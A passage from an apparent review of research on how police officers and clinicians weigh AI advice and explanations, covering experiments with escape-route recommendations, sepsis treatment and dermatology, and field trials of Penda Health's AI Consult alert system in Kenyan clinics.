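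Fogliato and colleagues propose a compromise that would keep the AI-first order. Radiologists would have to give written reasons or get a second radiologist's opinion only when they disagree with the AI about a critical finding and the AI's confidence is very high or very low. This would limit the extra work, but all of it would fall on people who overrule the AI, and someone in a hurry could avoid it by agreeing. The compromise would also depend on calibration, because if the AI were badly calibrated, radiologists who correctly rejected its most confident mistakes would have to justify their decisions.

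## How professionals' prior judgement shapes their response to explanations

A rule that professionals must justify their disagreements with an AI system rests on the assumption that some of those disagreements are mistakes. A radiologist may overrule the system because she has seen something it missed, or because she is reluctant to change her mind. An explanation could help in either case, since she can compare the AI's reasons with her own.

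Three experiments, two with Dutch police officers and one with American intensive-care clinicians, tested how professionals respond to explanations of AI advice. The explanations sometimes improved participants' opinion of the AI, but none of the experiments showed that explanations changed participants' decisions. However, the explanations mostly told participants things they already knew. The cases also had no right answers except those the researchers made up, so it is unclear how often participants should have changed their minds.

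### Advice that matches an officer's instincts

Street-level police officers sometimes have to seal off the area around a crime before the suspects get away. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, turned this task into three short scenarios: a burglary near the German border, a robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. Each included a map showing two places where the officer could wait. A mock AI, based on a system the Dutch police were developing, predicted the escape route and recommended one of the two places.

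The researchers knew from interviews with officers which location other officers would probably favour. Cash-machine robbers usually drive fast cars and take the motorway, so officers would expect to wait at the motorway entrance. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the expected location or the other one, and whether it gave a reason.

About 400 officers received the survey, and 124 completed at least one scenario, giving 294 responses. The officers rated their trust in each recommendation by answering five questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and chose a location. The table shows their average trust.

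| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended the expected location | 5.26 (56 responses) | 5.25 (76 responses) |
| AI recommended the other location | 4.73 (72 responses) | 4.98 (90 responses) |

Trust was 0.38 points, or about a third of a standard deviation, higher when the AI agreed with the officers' usual judgement (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). It was 0.13 points higher with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance (−0.13 to 0.40).

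Selten and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge matters far more than an explanation. Their average effects suggest this, but the confidence interval for explanations includes effects as large as the one they measured for agreement between the AI's advice and the professional's own judgement. The small gain from explanations came entirely from cases where the AI recommended the location the professional had not chosen, which is where an explanation would be most useful. However, the effect of explanations did not differ significantly between advice that matched the professional's judgement and advice that contradicted it (p = 0.42). A larger experiment could find that explanations help with contradictory advice or that they do nothing.

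### Did officers follow the advice?

Selten and colleagues write that officers "trust and follow" recommendations that fit their professional judgement. They tested directly whether officers trusted such recommendations more. For following, they tested only whether officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, and found that each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of following by about 1.28 (p = 0.045).

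The difference in trust between expected and unexpected advice corresponds to only a small difference in officers' chance of following it. In the researchers' regression, an officer with the average trust in expected advice had about a 59% chance of following it, compared with about 57% for an officer with the average trust in unexpected advice. Agreement between the advice and officers' expectations may also have affected their choices in ways that the trust questions missed, but the researchers do not report how often officers followed each kind of advice.

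The regression also implies that officers followed the AI in about 170 of the 294 responses, or 58%. If the advice had made no difference, officers who preferred the expected location would have matched the AI at most half the time, because it recommended the other location slightly more often. So the AI probably changed some officers' choices. Even if they accepted every recommendation of the expected location, they must have followed the AI in about 38 of the 162 responses where it recommended the other one.

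Some of those officers may have liked the other location anyway. Officers rated how well the recommendation fitted their own judgement on a seven-point scale. The unexpected advice averaged roughly 4.2, just above the midpoint and only about one point lower than the expected advice. Most officers therefore seem to have been choosing between two defensible places to wait, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an officer responds when convinced that the AI is wrong.

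A fifth group of participants chose a location without AI advice. Their choices would show how strongly officers preferred the expected location and how much the AI influenced them, but Selten and colleagues left this group out of the analysis because it was not relevant to their preregistered hypotheses.

### Why an unbiased officer would also trust agreement more

Selten and colleagues interpret the gap in trust as a sign of confirmation bias and as evidence that automation bias is less dangerous in street-level police work than in fields such as aviation. But an unbiased officer would also show a gap in trust.

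Suppose an officer is right to be 80% sure that the robbers will take the motorway, and the AI predicts the route correctly 75% of the time. In 100 such robberies, the robbers take the motorway 80 times, and the AI predicts this correctly in 60 of them. They take the other road 20 times, and the AI wrongly predicts the motorway in five of those. The AI is therefore right 60 times out of 65 (92%) when it agrees with the officer, and 15 times out of 35 (43%) when it disagrees.

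She should trust the same system much less when it disagrees with her than when it agrees, and she should wait at the motorway whatever it recommends. If the AI were right 90% of the time, and its errors were unrelated to hers, it would be right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, and she should follow it. Confirmation bias would make the difference between her trust in agreeing and disagreeing advice larger than her accuracy and the AI's justify. The scenarios had no right answer, so nobody can say how large a difference was justified.

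The two biases can also occur together. An officer can have less trust in a recommendation that contradicts their own judgement and still follow it because the computer produced it. To detect automation bias, researchers have to look at decisions rather than trust, and check whether people give up good choices when the AI contradicts them. Experts sometimes do, as the very experienced mammogram readers did when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category.

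Selten and colleagues cite some outside evidence for confirmation bias, an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) in which AI advice did not override decision-makers' existing stereotypes. They also caution that automation bias mostly develops in fields that have long used highly reliable systems, so officers who resist a new tool may stop resisting it after five years of reliable performance.

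### Explanations that give an expert nothing new

The AI's reasons in the escape-route experiment were one sentence long. The reason for the motorway location was that robbers often flee by motorway. The reason for the other location was that officers there could stop the suspects from reaching the neighbouring town. The researchers based these reasons on what police officers had told them, so an experienced officer probably knew both already and had weighed them before choosing. She would presumably have changed her mind at once if the reason had been that a camera had just recorded the car on the other road.

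Mehrotra and colleagues used richer explanations in their hotspot experiment. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, picked a hotspot for a police patrol, saw the AI's choice, and made a final choice. They saw the AI's reasons as text, graphics, or both, or not at all. Besides the 12 retired officers, 180 lay people took part, 45 for each format.

No format noticeably improved appropriate trust in either group on any of the four measures. Retired officers who saw text and graphics combined reported an average trust of 60.98 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41.23 for those who saw the other formats. Lay people showed no such difference (p = 0.48). Mehrotra and colleagues warn that explanations can raise trust without improving decisions.

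The officers' results are inconclusive because the higher average comes from about three people, so a single enthusiast or sceptic could have produced the gap. One officer who saw no explanations had rated their trust in predictive policing at 2 out of 10 beforehand and wrote that "you cannot train a system to do policing". Mehrotra and colleagues call the increase significant in their discussion but report no statistical test for the officers.

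The study's design also gave explanations little chance to help. Mehrotra and colleagues assigned the "correct" hotspots themselves. They classed the AI's trustworthiness as high in four rounds and low in the other four, according to how much data it had about the area, but made it right in two rounds of each kind. The amount of data therefore did not indicate when the AI was right, and participants could not have used even an accurate display of it to decide when to follow the advice.

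The officers' prior judgement was also partly made up for the experiment. They received notes on what "their" diary and the intelligence department suggested, and on how long they had supposedly worked in the area. The notes were right in all four rounds set in areas the officers supposedly knew well, and in one of the other four. A participant who followed the notes in familiar areas and the AI elsewhere would have been right in six of the eight rounds, but the officers averaged four. This may show that they combined two supplied sources poorly, but it is weaker evidence about whether they cling to what they learned in decades of police work.

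Half of the professionals wrote in their comments that they had reasoned for themselves first and then looked at the AI's recommendation. One found it useful to learn from the AI that a military unit was in the area, because the police would then have to work with the military. Unlike a percentage for "historical crime data", this was a new fact with a practical consequence. Among the lay participants, 12 said that they followed the AI when its explanation was hard to understand, so people can agree with the AI without being persuaded by its explanation.

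### Accepting part of a recommendation

Clinicians can accept some parts of a treatment recommendation without accepting others, whereas a police officer deciding where to wait has to choose one place. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 clinicians do this with AI advice on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two of the main treatments are fluids through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Physicians often disagree about how much of each to give, and when.

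The advice came from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results. For each group, it uses past patients' records to estimate which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses gives the best chance of survival. At the time of the study, nobody had shown in a trial that following its advice saves lives.

Each clinician treated four real patients on screen while thinking aloud. For each of two treatments, they decided whether to increase it, reduce it or leave it unchanged. They saw the first patient without AI advice, the second with a recommendation in words, and the third with a recommendation and a chart of feature scores. For the fourth, a chart compared five possible treatments and showed how often past clinicians had chosen each.

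When clinicians saw the AI's advice, 42% of their decisions matched it on both treatments, compared with 33% for clinicians who hadn't seen it. The study was too small to distinguish this gap from chance, and explanations made no clear difference to the rate. The clinicians still rated the advice 0.83 points more useful, on a seven-point scale, with the feature scores than with words alone (p = 0.018). They always saw the feature scores later, so some of this increase could reflect growing familiarity with the tool.

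Sivaraman and colleagues had picked four patients for whom the AI's recommendations departed from usual practice in the historical records. For two of them, however, the AI recommended what most of the senior physicians in the study decided without it. Much of the 42% was therefore agreement that needed no persuasion. For the other two patients, only six of about 36 decisions matched the AI's recommendation completely.

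In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three either accepted it whole or dismissed it, depending on how sure they were, and two always accepted at least part of it. The largest group, 12 clinicians, did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might accept the fluids but not the vasopressor, or hold the vasopressor in reserve for a couple of hours in case the fluids didn't work. Seniority doesn't seem to explain the differences, since both clinicians who always accepted some of the advice were senior physicians.

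Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of these to appropriate reliance, because the clinicians weighed several reasonable treatments and overrode the AI for specific reasons. That is plausible, but they had no right answer to check it against. Splitting a recommendation also carries a risk, because the model estimated the value of a combination of doses. Half of that combination is a different treatment, which the model may have rated poorly.

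Explanations sometimes changed a clinician's mind. One clinician had wanted to restart vasopressors but chose fluids after learning from the comparison chart that very few clinicians had restarted them for similar patients. Common practice isn't necessarily right, however, and other clinicians worried that the same information would steer novices towards common mistakes.

The feature scores explained why the model had placed a patient in a particular group, but not why that group should get fluids instead of vasopressors. One clinician couldn't see how a low result on a kidney test led to the recommended treatment, and rejected the advice. This was a sensible reaction, because the explanation didn't address the disagreement.

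Eleven clinicians mentioned that they would examine the patient for more information, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether extra fluid would help. One said they would do this if the AI disagreed with them. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025), a chapter that draws on research at the Dutch police's AI laboratory, also treats cross-checking as a third option besides following and rejecting advice. It describes a good explanation as one that offers grounds for choosing among the three. An experiment that makes people choose between their own answer and the AI's leaves out getting more evidence, which is often the most useful response to a disagreement.

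### What resistance prevents and what it costs

Selten and colleagues argue from their experiment that officers who weigh advice against their own knowledge can catch a faulty AI's mistakes, but that these officers' own mistakes will be hard to correct even with a fair and accurate AI. The argument is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test either claim because its scenarios had no right answers.

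*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment that recorded dermatologists' judgements before and after they saw an AI's advice, although it included no explanations. The 223 dermatologists had 15.5 years of experience on average. Each classified 24 skin lesions by moving a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider again. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 lesions.

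| | AI right (4,237 decisions) | AI wrong (1,115 decisions) | All (5,352 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist right before the advice | 2,853 (67.3%) | 569 (51.0%) | 3,422 (63.9%) |
| Dermatologist right after the advice | 2,986 (70.5%) | 490 (43.9%) | 3,476 (64.9%) |

The researchers report that accuracy rose from 63% to 65% and also that it rose by 1%. The counts in the table show that the gain was one percentage point, or 54 answers, which inconsistent rounding makes look like two. (The net gain of 57 mentioned earlier counts only changes towards the AI's answer. In nine decisions, dermatologists moved away from it, six times for the worse and three for the better.)

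Two other figures in the paper need correcting. It reports a Cohen's *d* of 4.5 for the improvement, which would be enormous. That number seems to be the standard deviation of the change, measured in percentage points, and the actual effect is about 0.2. The paper also reports that stated trust explained up to 24% of the variation in reliance, but the accompanying test statistics imply about 6%.

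When they disagreed with the AI, the dermatologists kept 487 right answers and 1,245 wrong ones, more than two errors for every correct answer. In nearly half of the cases where the AI was wrong, keeping their first answer didn't prevent an error, because that answer was also wrong. Selten and colleagues expect the same problem in policing, because officers won't correct an AI error that matches their own bias, and an AI trained on past human decisions is prone to such errors.

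By these counts, the dermatologists resisted correct advice slightly more often than wrong advice. They switched to the AI's answer in 10% of disagreements where it was right, and gave up a correct answer in 14% of those where it was wrong. Their resistance would still have been valuable if they had resisted mainly the wrong advice.

The scoring may account for some of this. Positions near the middle of the slider counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 38 to 42 on a benign lesion lost a correct answer, while gaining one could require a much longer move. When the researchers instead measured how far people moved, they found a slightly stronger response to correct advice. But on average, dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating.

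More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and were less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, so experience seems to have made them more cautious in general rather than better at recognising bad advice. The effect was small, and dermatologists with more than five years of experience gained about as much accuracy from the AI as those with less.

Whether caution about AI advice helps depends on who is usually right when the professional and the AI disagree. When the dermatologists disagreed with the AI, it was right 71% of the time, so they should have deferred to it more often. Clinicians in the trial with deliberately biased models would have done better to defer less. Both groups would have needed a record of past disagreements and their outcomes to know this.

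### Telling sound expertise from confirmation bias

Experts with sound judgement should keep their first answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong. To test this, researchers need each expert's first answer and stated confidence in it, a known right answer, and an AI whose accuracy the experts know. They can then compare what the experts did with what someone who correctly weighed the expert's record against the AI's would have done, as in the motorway example.

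In the dermatologist study, participants with more confidence in their first answers gave up fewer correct ones, but they were not significantly less likely to accept correct advice. This looks like expertise, because the more confident dermatologists resisted the AI's errors more often without clearly resisting its corrections. But the researchers inferred confidence from how close the slider was to either end, and an answer at the end has to move further before it counts as changed, so part of the result may come from the scoring. Asking the dermatologists how sure they were would have avoided this problem.

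Confirmation bias should also affect how people judge reasons. Researchers could give physicians arguments that contain a known mistake, such as a misreported blood pressure, and randomly vary whether each argument supports or opposes the physician's first diagnosis. If physicians noticed the mistake in 70% of the opposing arguments but only 30% of the supporting ones, they would be applying a double standard, whether or not their diagnoses were right.

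In a similar test, one group of officers would choose a location and then learn that a camera had recorded the car on the other road, while another group would learn this before choosing. If the motorway was the final choice far more often in the first group, the likely reason would be commitment to their earlier choice, because both groups had the same training and evidence. Neither test requires knowing where the suspects went, so researchers could also use them for crime forecasts and sepsis treatment, where the right answer may never be known.

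## How clinicians use AI advice in working hospitals and clinics

Clinicians with a full waiting room may never open an AI tool's advice, or may read it after the patient has gone to the pharmacy. In experiments, by contrast, researchers show participants the advice. Since 2024, researchers have followed the everyday use of one tool, AI Consult, at Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a version in which the language model GPT-4o checks the officer's notes during the visit and raises coloured alerts. Before that version, officers had to ask for advice.

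### Why Penda stopped waiting for clinicians to ask

The first version, from February 2024, was a button in the patient record. A clinician who pressed it could choose a full consultation of several paragraphs, a one-paragraph summary or a treatment plan. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found from the system's logs that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months.

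The logs also show that clinicians favored the shorter explanation. By September 2024, 58% of the visits with AI advice used only the summary and 9% used only the full consultation, which discussed alternative diagnoses and gaps in the examination and usually added a teaching point. Penda had introduced the summary because clinicians found the full version too long for a busy clinic. The full version's share halved, but the number of visits that used it rose from 305 to 1,731 because use of the whole tool grew tenfold. Obong'o and colleagues therefore overstate the decline when they write that clinicians almost completely abandoned the full version.

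Clinicians rated 31% of the AI's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable review by a panel of physicians, who examined 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the full consultation. The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and the final notes reflected that advice in 67 of them. By contrast, the panel judged that the AI had reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 visits and had failed to do so in 548. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians took up harmful advice more readily than helpful advice.

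That may be true, but in some of the 67 cases the clinician probably made the same mistake as the AI independently. In 37 of the 115 harmful responses, the AI had left out an important diagnosis. If the clinician hadn't thought of it either, it would be missing from the final notes whether or not she followed the advice. She might also have chosen an unsuitable drug before she saw the advice. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of all the reviewed visits, so they are less likely to have copied its mistakes wholesale.

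Another weakness of a button is that clinicians press it when they already have doubts. Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians often skipped the tool if a case looked familiar, and they recommend designs that don't rely on clinicians to ask for advice, because overconfident ones won't. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, which gave her little reason to ask for help. The newer, automatic version of AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

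Njeri could act on the alert without first being convinced that the boy had a heart defect, because she only had to listen with a stethoscope, which gave her evidence of her own.

### Green, yellow and red

The automatic version, introduced in January 2025, runs a check each time the clinician finishes one of five parts of the record: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a ringing bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change their decision.

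Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. Korom and colleagues report that by then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next, and it was uncomfortable to take that back. Clinicians in experiments become committed to an answer once they have recorded it, and here they had also told the patient. Checking each part of the record as the clinician finishes it catches the decision earlier.

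A check can also come too early. In testing, acknowledging a red alert about one part of the record triggered a check of the next part, which the clinician was still writing. The unfinished notes produced another red alert, and the cycle repeated. Engineers removed the trigger. They added the green tick after noticing that clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. Penda also had to relax its standards for the patient's history, because the model was raising red alerts about details that clinicians there did not normally record. Penda kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

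When many clinicians began using the tool at once, it also became so slow that its advice arrived too late. Penda rebuilt the software to answer in under three seconds on average. It preferred a fast model to one that reasons at length, because even excellent advice is of little use after the patient has left.

The colours are a kind of confidence display, so it matters whether they match the actual risk of error. Independent physicians later rated a sample of the visits without seeing the colours. The table shows how often they found an error, grouped by the last colour the AI gave for that part of the visit.

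| Last colour | Error in tests | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 31% | 21% | 34% |

For diagnosis and treatment, red meant a much higher chance of error than green, but for tests, the colour did not predict errors. The physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits with a green tick, so a clinician who read the tick as approval of her plan would be trusting it too much.

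### Fewer errors in the notes

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Fifty-seven clinicians had it and 49 did not. For the second group, the model ran silently and the software recorded alerts that nobody saw. The study covered about 39,600 visits. (Its headline figure is 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579.)

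A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each came from. The main comparison starts in March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. Korom and colleagues report how much errors fell and how many visits it took to avoid one error. The approximate error rates in the table follow from those two figures.

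| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) | 4% |

Even with the tool, the raters found a treatment error in about half of the visits. Some of these errors must reflect how the raters judged. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error was 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the raters couldn't tell which group a visit came from, their disagreement can't easily create a difference between the groups, but it makes it hard to know how serious the avoided errors were.

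A more troubling possibility is that the tool partly improved the notes rather than the care. The physicians rating the care saw only the clinicians' notes, and AI Consult reads the same notes and flags missing information. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician listened to a child's chest but didn't write it down, the raters would have counted that against her. An alert that made her record it would have removed the error without changing the child's care. This could explain much of the gain in history-taking, but it is a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong diagnoses and unsuitable drugs, which the raters also recorded.

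Checking made visits longer. The median visit was 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the model had run many checks.

Eight days after a visit, Penda phoned patients to ask how they were. Of those treated with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients responded, and their answers may not be a good guide to the quality of care. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if they had received inappropriate medicines (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones), perhaps because they had been given the medicine they expected.

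OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Most of the other researchers worked for Penda. Both organisations therefore had an interest in a favourable result. This does not make the results wrong, and the random assignment and blinded ratings are strengths of the study.

### What coaching changed

In the first month, clinicians barely responded to the red alerts. At the start, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both among clinicians who could see the alerts and among those who couldn't. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and decided to push clinicians harder to act on them.

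In each clinic, a respected clinician was chosen to coach colleagues. Training sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved a patient's care. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so coaches asked them to write during the visit, when an alert could still change the patient's care. Managers also sent each clinician their rate of unresolved red alerts and showed how they ranked among their colleagues. Many were surprised by their ranking.

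The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors also grew (last two columns of the table), although the intervals for the two periods overlap. Among the tenth of clinicians with the most unresolved alerts, the rate rose again towards the end, which suggests that some had stopped engaging.

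OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) calls this effort crucial and says that model performance is no longer the limiting factor. The study can't quite support either claim, because coaching wasn't the only change. During the first month, Penda also made the tool much faster and rewrote its instructions to the model. The red alerts were also not reliably visible early on.

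From March onwards, the study compared clinicians who had both AI Consult and coaching with clinicians who had neither. Only the AI Consult group received personal figures and a ranking, and learning that they did worse than most of their colleagues might have made clinicians more careful even without the tool. If the other group had received similar feedback on their notes, the study would have shown how much the alerts themselves contributed.

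A target based on unresolved alerts also penalizes clinicians who correctly reject a bad alert as much as those who overlook a good one. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. The easiest way for her to improve her score would have been to prescribe something worse for the patient. The most compliant tenth of clinicians reached an unresolved-alert rate of zero by the end, which isn't obviously better than a rate of 5%.

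Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check of at least one part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for the group without the tool. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the tool was teaching clinicians. It probably was, but they may have been learning either medicine or how to write notes that the model wouldn't flag. The figures would look the same in either case.

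### A randomised trial without the incentives

Researchers usually evaluate language models for healthcare retrospectively, as *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) notes, but AI Consult is an exception. Four days after the first study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a trial of almost the same tool in Penda's clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Unlike the first study, this trial added no incentives to use the tool.

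The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officer had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officer did not (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

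WEMU reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the raw share of failures was slightly higher with AI. The adjusted result points the other way because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it, while at another, 401 saw an officer without it and 1,088 with it. Comparing patients within the same clinic is fairer, and it shows a lower failure rate with the tool, but not by enough to rule out chance.

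The trial was big enough to reliably detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller reduction. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to approve the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) recorded by clinicians who had the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues found little difference in the specific actions they could check. Clinicians in the two groups were about equally likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnose high blood pressure, and refer malnourished children to a nutritionist, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. The interface also let clinicians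 copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may partly have been rating text the AI wrote.

The only sign that the tool changed behaviour was lower spending on antibiotics, by 15 US cents per patient after adjustment. Running the model cost four cents.

The lack of coaching may explain why this trial found less than the first study. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so officers do not seem to have spent three extra minutes on alerts, as the coached clinicians did. The comparison group also differed. About half of Penda's officers had been using the tool until the week before. If the new assignment was independent of the old one, many officers in the group without the tool had probably kept the habits they learned from it, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

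The trial was more independent than the first study. The Gates Foundation funded it, and the global health organisation PATH, where Mateen works, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help with the tool but had no part in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial also recorded in unusual detail how clinicians responded to advice in ordinary work. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them. It rated the advice as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 and was neutral about the other 40. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

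The panel considered the officer's decision justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Officers rejected the advice in only 232 cases. Even if the panel disapproved of every rejection and every full acceptance, it must also have disapproved of at least 289 partial acceptances, which is half of them. The true number is likely to be higher, since the panel presumably approved of many officers who followed good advice in full.

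The researchers who watched intensive-care clinicians treat sepsis on screen favoured this kind of partial acceptance, but they had no right answers to test it against. The Kenyan panel judged which answers were right, and by its standards, accepting only part of the advice was often a mistake. For example, an officer might add the test recommended in an alert but still prescribe the unnecessary antibiotic.

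The panel worked from the records, however, and an officer may have had reasons she didn't write down, such as a drug being out of stock or a patient being unable to pay for a test. Clinicians in the earlier study had asked for advice that took more account of which drugs were available locally. The records show that officers often departed from good advice, but we can't tell from a software log how many had read it carefully and how many had just clicked to close the window.

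### Time and working conditions

Older field studies found that a clinic's routines can matter as much as the AI's answer. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, examined the use of a Google system in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses photographed patients' eyes to check for retinal damage caused by diabetes. They had been sending the photographs to specialists, who could take weeks to reply. The AI was supposed to answer within minutes, while the patient was still there.

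As a sensible precaution, the system did not grade poor images. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, and the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months. Nurses were frustrated when it rejected a photograph that they could read themselves. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, because each image had to be uploaded.

Patients whose images the system rejected were supposed to see a specialist at another hospital. For some, that meant a long journey and a day without pay, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part at all. Refusing to answer when uncertain is the cautious choice in a laboratory, but in these clinics it placed a burden on patients, and nurses responded to that burden rather than to anything on the screen. The study observed how people worked and did not measure whether patients' eyesight benefited.

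### Results that radiologists could examine

Professionals can weigh AI advice only if they have time and something to compare it with. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The departments used AI to help diagnose breast cancer and lung cancer and to estimate the age of children's bones. In all three, the AI's results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which left radiologists less certain than before.

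Only the lung specialists consistently used the AI's results in their final judgements. They worked to understand how a result could fit with what they knew and had seen. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the AI contributed little to their decisions, even though the hospital was officially using it in all three.

Part of the reason may be what the AI gave them to examine. When the AI marks a spot on a lung scan, a radiologist can look at the surrounding images and decide whether she has missed a nodule. If the AI estimates a child's bone age at 11 years and she estimates 12, she has no obvious way to find out which is better. This doesn't explain the breast department, where radiologists also had an image to go back to. An observational study of three departments can't separate the effect of the type of result from the effects of work pressure or the habits of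 a particular group of specialists. But it does show that using an AI's result properly took extra work, and that the hospital got little from the tool where nobody did that work.

### Who receives the alert

*"The Human Body Is a Black Box"* (Sendak et al., 2020) describes Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system at Duke University Hospital that estimates which emergency patients have or will develop sepsis. Its alerts go first to nurses on the hospital's rapid response team, who watch a screen showing the patients at risk. The nurses look into the case and phone the emergency physician, who decides on the treatment.

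The physician therefore hears about the risk from a nurse who knows the patient's record and can answer questions. In a sense the nurse supplies the explanation, although she can't say why the model produced its score. Sendak and colleagues, who both built and evaluated the system, argue that making a model interpretable is not enough to make it trustworthy in a hospital. They focused on training, evidence of the system's performance, and regular feedback from staff, and they left the decision to the physician. This arrangement takes a lot of nurses' time, and nurses must be willing to phone physicians who may not want to hear from them.

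Another sepsis system, TREWS, sends alerts to the clinicians treating the patient. Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who used it. Their trust in the system came from experience with it and from the endorsement of experts, and didn't require them to understand machine learning. They saw TREWS as something they worked with rather than a substitute for their judgement.

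In a companion study of TREWS at five hospitals, the same team found that clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. They dismissed or did not confirm the rest, which is not necessarily a failing, since a warning system for a deadly disease should accept some false alarms. Patients with sepsis whose alert was confirmed within three hours had antibiotics ordered almost two hours earlier than other patients with sepsis. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians probably confirmed the clearest cases fastest, and those patients might have received early antibiotics without an alert.

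### Who answers for an error

At Penda, as in the other systems, the clinician remains responsible for the decision, but the software records its advice, so reviewers can later check what it recommended. They did this after staff filed 12 safety reports, including one death in each group, during the first study of the automatic alerts. One case was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The AI had repeatedly recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician ever saw those alerts, because the software did not always display alerts properly and was not yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

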